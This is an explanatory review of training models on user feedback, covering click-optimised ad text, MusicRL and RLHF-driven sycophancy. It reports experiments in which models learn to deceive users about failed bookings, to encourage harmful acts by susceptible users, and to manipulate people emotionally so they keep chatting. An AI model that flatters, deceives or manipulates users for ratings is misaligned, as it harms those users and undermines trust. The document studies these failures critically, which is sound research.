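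For one post, the old method produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", and ChatGPT produced "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" ChatGPT's line is clearer, but its click-through rate was 56% of the other's. Zeng and colleagues think lines like ChatGPT's sound like marketing. The old line may also have done well because it breaks off, so people had to click to find out what the petition was for. If so, click-through rate partly measures how much information a subject line leaves out.

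Subject lines that ChatGPT wrote from scratch reduced visits to Nextdoor by 6.5% compared with the old method. Telling it to extract the most interesting part of the post instead reduced the drop to 2.8%, but no prompt made ChatGPT alone better than the old method.

The team then trained a reward model on about 50,000 examples from earlier A/B tests, in which some users had received the old line and others ChatGPT's. They used only posts sent at least 300 times and left out near-ties. The reward model, a small version of GPT-3, predicted the winner 66.85% of the time. Always choosing the old line would have been right about 60% of the time.

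In the live system, the reward model chose between the two lines for each post. Zeng and colleagues call this rejection sampling, but they did not train the generator on the chosen lines. Compared with the old method, visits rose by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. The results table has no margins of error, which matters for gains this small.

The reward model's published error rates imply that it chose ChatGPT's line for only about 22% of posts, so much of the improvement over ChatGPT alone came from rejecting generated lines. The team also trained a generator on the winning lines, but it mostly reproduced the old ones. Letting the reward model choose among up to five ChatGPT lines raised its scores but didn't clearly increase engagement further.

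Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a more recent system at Meta that also doesn't change the generator's parameters. A language model writes five versions of a human-written message, and a reward model trained on past A/B tests ranks them. Using this ranking, the language model writes five more. After human review, the best candidates go into a live test that gradually sends more traffic to the versions that perform well.

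In the largest test, 5.1 million people received either one of 40 generated promotional emails or one of 10 human-written ones. The best generated email had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. This comparison favours the generated emails, because 40 attempts are more likely than 10 to include an exceptional one. At least half of the 40 generated emails did no better than the average human email.

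The reward model alone would not have identified the winner, which it ranked 19th. Its top-ranked candidate came 43rd out of 50. Extra rounds of rewriting reduced the average gain from 0.36 points after one round to 0.16 after three, as measured by a separate reward model trained on other experiments. Lee and colleagues therefore use the reward model to choose what to test, then send whatever does best with users.

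### Two clips and a trophy

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained a music generator on its users' choices. Google had put MusicLM, which turns a text description into music, on a public website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and users could give a trophy to the one they preferred, with no instructions about what to listen for. The team kept only choices by users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

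The team compared users' choices with two narrower rewards. The first was an automatic score for how well the music matched the text. The second predicted the sound-quality scores of paid raters, who were told to ignore whether the music was any good. The team trained one version of MusicLM on these two rewards, one on users' choices, and one on the two rewards and then users' choices. Experienced listeners then compared the results on 101 prompts.

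| Training reward | Preferred to the original MusicLM (ties excluded) |
|---|---|
| Text match and sound quality | 83% |
| Users' choices | 74% |
| Both, one after the other | 87% |

The version trained on both also beat the version without users' choices 66% of the time, so the trophies added something the narrower rewards had missed. But the listeners weren't the users who had given the trophies, and they were told to consider text match and sound quality as well as overall appeal, which may have favoured the version trained only on those two qualities.

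The reasons for the users' choices are unclear. The clip with the better text match won the trophy 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the better sound quality won 53.3% of the time, both close to chance. A reward model trained on the choices was 60% accurate, but only 56% when given just three to five seconds of audio, so users seem to care about how the music develops. Cideron and colleagues conclude that matching the prompt wasn't a main reason for the choices. However, both clips came from the same model and prompt. If they usually matched the prompt about equally well, even a user who cared about the match would have had to choose on other grounds.

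Musical taste also limits how accurate such a reward can be. When members of the team judged 156 of the pairs, they agreed with the users 60% of the time, no better than the reward model. Training on users' choices led to over-optimisation after fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimise, so the team used the users' choices last and only briefly.

### Few successors train on users' choices

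More recent music generators mostly get their preferences from sources other than users. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) builds its preference pairs from automatic scores, and the *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes reward models trained on annotations collected for the purpose. The survey *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) still calls MusicRL's collection the largest known set of human preferences for generated music.

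Apart from Midjourney's reported training on users' picks, the closest successor among image generators comes from advertising. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) trains a generator of product pictures with a reward model that predicts clicks. A further training step keeps the backgrounds appropriate to the product, since a picture can attract clicks without suiting it. *ImageGem* (2025) gives outside researchers a dataset of real users' interactions with image generators, but leaves learning from those users' implicit feedback to future work.

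Reward-guided generation has also been applied to video advertising, for example in *AgenticGen* (2026), but the reward for a video can come from annotators or automatic scores instead of viewers.

### Who benefits from a click

Clicks and trophies avoid several problems with chat feedback. Each judgement clearly belongs to one item, and comparing items made for the same ad, post or prompt removes the effect of the topic. Feedback also arrives quickly. Nextdoor checks its reward model against new clicks every day and retrains it if accuracy drops by more than 10%. The signals are still noisy, though, and click records don't show whether people benefited from clicking.

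Advertisers request the text that AdLlama writes, but the reward comes from readers. If a bookshop's new ad draws more clicks, the shop benefits if some of those readers buy a book. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases are the real goal and say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report neither sales nor costs. Lee and colleagues don't report purchases either. Advertisers also compete for the same readers, so part of one shop's gain may come from its competitors.

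The benefit to platforms is better documented than the benefit to readers. Nextdoor and Alibaba's team both report higher revenue, but none of these studies asked readers whether they benefited. Readers benefit if an ad leads them to something they want, and lose a little time if it only makes them curious.

Recommender systems have the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that adds an ad's expected revenue to its estimated value to users, but in one version that estimate consisted entirely of predicted clicks. *MTRec* (2025), on short videos, starts from the point that people can be disappointed by a video they clicked on, but its live test measured success by viewing time, which rose by about 7%.

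MusicRL comes closest to measuring value to the user, because the person who picks the better clip is the one who asked for the music and has heard both. On Nextdoor, the choice of subject line also affects the neighbour who wrote the post. For a post that began "Good morning neighbors", ChatGPT wrote the subject line "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car", and the reward model correctly predicted that it would get more clicks. Nextdoor emails a post to 600 people on average, and the click-through rate doesn't measure whether the post's author wanted them to receive that subject line.

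## Why approval signals reward flattery

Chat users often rate answers about their own plans or opinions, whereas most people who see an ad or a subject line have no stake in its wording. If a user is wrong, an assistant that agrees may get a thumbs-up that it would not get for a correction. Whether training makes the assistant more sycophantic depends on how the reward scores agreement and how strongly the developer optimizes for that reward.

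### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the exact condition under which RLHF amplifies sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. The correct answer is no. All possible answers can be divided into those that agree with the user and those that correct them, with p as the probability that the reference model agrees.

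As with the bedtime stories, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write each one, and let M_correct be the same average for the corrections. The agreeing answers then have a total probability of p × M_agree / Z, and the corrections have (1 − p) × M_correct / Z. Dividing the first by the second removes Z:

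odds of agreeing after training = [p / (1 − p)] × M_agree / M_correct

Agreement with the false belief therefore increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. When β is large, training changes the model little and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition is approximately that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correct ones.

Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.6. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees under two ways of scoring the corrections.

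| Scores of the corrections | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 21.6% | 25.9% | 40.5% |
| One in ten 1.0, the others 0.4 | 22.0% | 22.9% | 4.3% |

In the first row, the agreeing answers lead by only 0.1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that means users would pick the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, yet hard training doubles the rate of agreement. In the second row, the average correction scores even lower (0.46), so light training again increases agreement. Hard training reduces it because it concentrates on the few excellent corrections. A developer can't predict the effect of hard training from average rewards alone.

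The effect of training also depends on how often the reference model already agrees. If it agreed in only 1 of 1,000 answers, the training that doubled the rate in the first row would raise the rate to about 2.7 in 1,000. Similarly, the outcome of best-of-N sampling depends on how common agreement is among the highest-scoring answers.

### How the reward comes to favour agreement

This part of the theory applies to any given reward, including predicted hearts and thumbs as well as rewards based on annotators' choices. Shapira and colleagues then ask when a reward model trained on choices will favour agreement. The answer depends only on choices between an agreeing answer and a correction. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the gap in average reward between the two equals the average log-odds that people pick the agreeing answer.

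Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections because log-odds give great weight to one-sided results. With β = 1 and the same 20% starting rate, training would still raise agreement to about 25%, because the policy would drop the absurd answers and keep the plausible ones. Training may therefore make flattery subtler if users punish only the blatant kind.

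Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. That is a minority, but it is a high error rate for questions with known answers. Some of the difference in scores may come from style, since the two instructions also produced different tones and the team did not control for length.

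In a second experiment, they drew several answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The formula almost guarantees this, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. More usefully, a gap measured on one model's answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another's. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

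Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. Products that train on user feedback nearly always work this way. They didn't test this, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, provide some relevant evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how much answers agreed with users in three public datasets of human preferences.

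Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who bring their own questions. When these users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the less agreeable answer was chosen 2.3 points more often. This pattern fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Across all prompts, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than Arena's voters did.

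Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where the user is right. Their published shares imply that, when two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52.5% in the third. The table above shows that even 52.5% can be enough if that rate also holds where the user is wrong and the developer trains hard.

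### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β ln( M_agree / M_correct )

or zero if that is negative. In the first row of the table, λ is 0.1, which cancels the agreeing answers' lead and keeps agreement at 20%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this one is closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. It therefore gives up as little as possible of whatever else the training taught, but it leaves the original 20% in place.

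Applying the penalty is harder than deriving it. The developer has to know which of the user's beliefs are false and needs a detector for agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy trained against the detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so the team suggests a single value that holds the average rate steady. The team hasn't tested its version of the penalty, but it cites an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

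### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its more detailed second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to more causes.

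OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one update. This update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among others, and one of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It also found that memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally does.

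Adding a new reward signal could reverse which responses training favors. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs reward scores agreement 0.5 higher than corrections. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward 0.1, corrections lead by 0.22. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.02, so training favors agreement instead. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so outsiders can't check whether something like this happened.

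Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release checks included no test for it. Managers chose to rely on the A/B results over the testers' impressions. But the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up could do well on that test because it was sycophantic, so the test provided little independent evidence.

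By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then announced changes to both training and testing:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a release even when A/B tests look good.
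- Release checks will include tests for sycophancy, and hands-on testing will count for more.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Training will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and users will have more control over the model's personality.

OpenAI's account of this episode suggests that the thumbs reward likely contributed to the update's failure, but it doesn't show how much, or whether the update would have failed without it. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and the company published no comparison in which it removed only the thumbs reward. People often cite the episode as proof that user feedback makes models sycophantic, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's account supports.

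### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), studied how often models take the user's side and what happens when they do. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on requests for personal advice. The main comparison used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the writer. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions in another collection, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

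The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit cases was zero by design. The rates also leave out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected what the user did. The models were very lenient when they took a side, but a typical model did so explicitly in only 885 of 3,027 answers to general advice questions.

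In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as readily as commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved. Afterwards they rated themselves, the conflict and the chatbot on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Endorsing version compared with disapproving version |
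|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% |
| Intention to use the chatbot again | +13% |

Trust in the chatbot also rose, by 6–9%. The other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts from the forum, found larger effects on judgement. Telling readers that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on them. Participants often described the flattering version as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have recognised it as flattery.

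In these experiments, people gave better ratings to answers that made them less willing to apologise, which shows why an approval signal is risky. But the experiments had no neutral version because, according to Cheng and colleagues, readers tended to take neutral answers as endorsement. The ratings therefore compare answers that said "you were right" with answers that said "you were wrong", and can't show whether people would prefer flattery to a tactful answer that raised the other person's point of view.

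### Sycophancy that was already there

The theory, the GPT-4o episode and these experiments all concern approval, so even together they don't show that engagement training causes sycophancy. None of the researchers trained a model to lengthen conversations or bring users back. In its tests with hearts, Meta did train on a live signal, but it mainly found a more cheerful tone, which is not the same as agreeing with something false.

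A model may also be sycophantic before it is trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with three to eight billion parameters. They used three tests: whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, repeats the user's opinions, or flatters users who ask for advice. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

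Human approval isn't the only source of flattery. The imitation stage increased flattery in advice much more than preference training did. In OLMo 3, the score was 52.9% for the original model, 83.9% after imitation and 87.9% after preference training. The largest increase in opinion-matching late in training, 11.7 points, came from OLMo 3's final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

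These findings are compatible with the theory, which explains how training changes an existing rate of agreement, not where that rate came from. Approval could also have acted indirectly. Much of the imitation data came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training, so Yang and colleagues can't rule out that the small models copied flattery that human approval had produced in the larger ones. In all three models, preferred answers also matched an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more closely than rejected ones did. None of the three had trained on signals from a live product.

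Training on an AI judge's scores instead of people's can still encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge whose written criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values. The team had picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

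### Would users leave?

A company might reply that flattery is bad for business because people eventually tire of an assistant that always agrees. If so, a reward based on retention would discourage flattery even if hearts and thumbs encourage it. Some evidence supports this. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which people had less trust in systems that rarely challenged them, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days, partly because of what users told it.

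Other evidence suggests the opposite. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the flattering version, but they said this after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they did return. Sharma and colleagues found that real Claude conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

Departures could also make the signal worse. Suppose 60 of 100 users like flattery and 40 dislike it, and half of those 40 leave. The next reward model then learns from the remaining users, 75% of whom like flattery, up from 60%. A company would notice the loss only if it counted the people who had left. Retention is a better safeguard than thumbs ratings in this respect, but it doesn't show whether users return for good advice or for reassurance. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out which effect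 is stronger.

### How sycophantic current models are

Simple tests no longer reveal much sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried several standard probes, such as a false premise or pushback against a correct answer, on four models and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompting method. The samples were tiny, but the result suggests developers have largely fixed the obvious failures. On ten posts from the Reddit forum, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing of the conflict half the time under ordinary step-by-step prompting.

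Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a much larger test of 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, using 3,298 messages written to invite wrongful agreement. The best model wrongly agreed 0.18% of the time and the worst 47.88%. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, so these aren't rates for real conversations, but the result suggests that personalisation, which OpenAI had offered as part of its answer to sycophancy, could make it worse.

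*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports scores that Anthropic published from an automated audit it designed and ran on its own models. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. These scores can't be compared with the percentages above.

Most outside researchers test models through the programming interface for developers, where responses may differ from those in the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two routes for four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports in its title that the routes differ. The wide range across models shows that a capable assistant can avoid most wrongful agreement. But none of these tests compares versions of the same model trained with and without user feedback, so they don't show what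 role that feedback played.

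## Training experiments in which models manipulate susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users and compared it with the original to test whether the feedback made it more harmful. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

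### Training on simulated thumbs

Each round of training had four steps.

1. The model held 160 conversations, each starting from a different situation.
2. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up, and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down.
4. The team updated the model on these twenty conversations with KTO and began the next round.

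The team used four settings, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded the wrong behaviour.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
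| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky acts | A good experience after trying the act | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding notice. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the software's error message, so they gave false confirmations good ratings before they could find out that the booking had failed. The model often agreed with users' political views before training, and agreed more strongly afterwards.

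Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Why two users in a hundred are enough

Most people presumably don't want a chatbot to encourage their addiction, so the team ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Susceptible users gave high ratings to encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

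Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to advise everyone else appropriately.

Comparing average ratings shows why. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92 |
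| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

If a share q of users is susceptible and encouragement raises their ratings by g points, targeting them adds q × g to the average, which is positive however small q is. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. It doesn't include q, because it applies to each prompt separately and the notes about the user are part of the prompt. The share of susceptible users mainly affects how quickly the model can learn, since 160 conversations would include only about three of them.

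Targeting is harder when the notes are unclear. In this example, encouraging a susceptible user gains 5 points and encouraging anyone else loses 6. Encouragement therefore gains points on average only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are susceptible, a clue only 1.2 times as common among them as among others is enough to reach that threshold. If only 2% are susceptible, the clue has to be about 59 times as common.

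The team also asked a model trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but they caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

### What averages miss

In the example, a company that compared average ratings would see them rise from 7.92 to 8.02. If it checked random conversations, it would find the harmful behaviour in about one in fifty. A standard safety test might find none, because its prompts don't contain the details that trigger the behaviour.

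Williams and colleagues gave their models two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. The sycophancy tests measured whether a model changed its quiz answers to suit the user's guess, and whether it praised a piece of work more if the user liked it or had written it. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when every user had been susceptible. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained models' scores no longer differed from the original model's.

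The harmful behaviour sometimes carried over to other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on risky acts also lied about bookings. The standard tests didn't measure this kind of behaviour. A language model judge could recognise the more blatant cases in replies to prompts like those used in training, but outside testers wouldn't normally have such prompts.

### Safety data and a judge

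The team tried to prevent the harm by adding existing safety data to every round. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer.

The other approach used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

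In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the other two settings, the judge missed much of the subtle steering, even though in the booking setting it had been told that users couldn't see errors and that hiding an error was deceptive.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

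Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to give such feedback, and that an equivalent experiment on people would be expensive and might be unethical. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' judgements produced models that misled real people about factual and coding questions. Claude users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, which makes it more plausible that some real users would give such feedback.

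The simulation produced a rating for every conversation, whereas few real users rate anything. If 2% of users are susceptible and 2% of those leave a rating, only one user in 2,500 provides the relevant feedback. A product with 100 million users would still have 40,000 such people, but their ratings would be noisier than the simulated ones.

Some of the situations were also artificial, because the booking software always failed and risky acts tended to turn out well. The team says it wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

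Another objection is that the notes practically tell the model who is susceptible. The team tested this by changing the clues:

- When the only difference in the notes was whether users liked red or blue, the model learned to target the susceptible group faster than when the notes called them gullible. The word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious.
- When there were no notes and the user's message contained only subtle hints, the model had difficulty in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones.
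- When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

These results show that the model doesn't need an explicit label to identify susceptible users. But half of the users in these tests were susceptible, which makes weak clues much more useful than they would be if only 2% were. The evidence that a model can target a very small group still comes from the version with clear notes. A chatbot that remembers past conversations might have notes that are just as informative.

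Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve, which is reasonable, but their experiments didn't test it.

### Larger models and longer conversations

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO instead of KTO and made half the users susceptible. Their main measure was how much more harmful the replies to susceptible users were than the replies to other users. GPT-4.1-mini scored the harm, and its scores agreed with human annotators' scores almost as well as the annotators' scores agreed with one another.

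In the therapy setting, larger models targeted susceptible users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting. But the correlation was +0.81 for advice on risky acts and +0.72 for political questions, so larger models did more harm in those settings.

To explain the difference, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. They told the model it was a therapist, added notes that some users were easily persuaded, and removed differences in the users' writing style. The correlation then moved close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs to be careful, but they are also better at detecting from tone that a user wants approval.

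Safety training rather than size appears to have protected the larger models in the therapy setting. Two models with seven billion parameters and no such training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that GRPO also helps, because it can reinforce only what a model writes in a handful of attempts at the same prompt. By contrast, choosing the ten best of 160 conversations makes it easier for a rare harmful reply to enter the training data. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to today's much larger ones.

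In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used longer therapy-like conversations and tested whether training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more deceptive in general. They trained the model to imitate the conversations that simulated users rated highest. When no users were biased towards harmful advice, the trained model was deceptive in 27.9% of test cases. The rate was 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% when 20% were, and 36.5% when all were.

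Hu and colleagues emphasise the result with 10% biased users, but it is weak evidence. The published percentages imply that the test had only about 180 questions, so the increase amounts to four or five answers. The result when all users were biased is more convincing.

### Competing for an audience

A model can also learn to mislead people without knowing anything about them as individuals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty audience members, who chose between two versions of each message. One method trained the models to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, and a second also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

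The models' prompts included an instruction to remain truthful. GPT-4o checked the models' messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows how often it found each kind before and after training with the second method.

| Content | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
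| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases were small. The paper's abstract makes them look larger by reporting relative changes, such as 188.6% more disinformation for a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although they come from different training methods. The 6.3% gain means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

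Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the simulated sales result, but it doesn't show whether people preferred the pitches because of misleading claims.

Some of those claims may have been mistakes. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) distinguishes accidental fabrication from deception, but GPT-4o's check for misrepresentation doesn't separate the two.

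### Chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Some people say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to delay them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye.

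Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

The team then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They then received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave or keep chatting.

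| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

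A reward based on further messages would therefore favour all of these replies over a polite goodbye, whereas Meta's reward for hearts favoured the goodbye.

However, the audit doesn't show that training on engagement caused the manipulative replies. The characters' descriptions or the fiction in the models' training data could also have produced them. Of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, Chai had the lowest rate, even though its published system selected replies likely to keep users talking.

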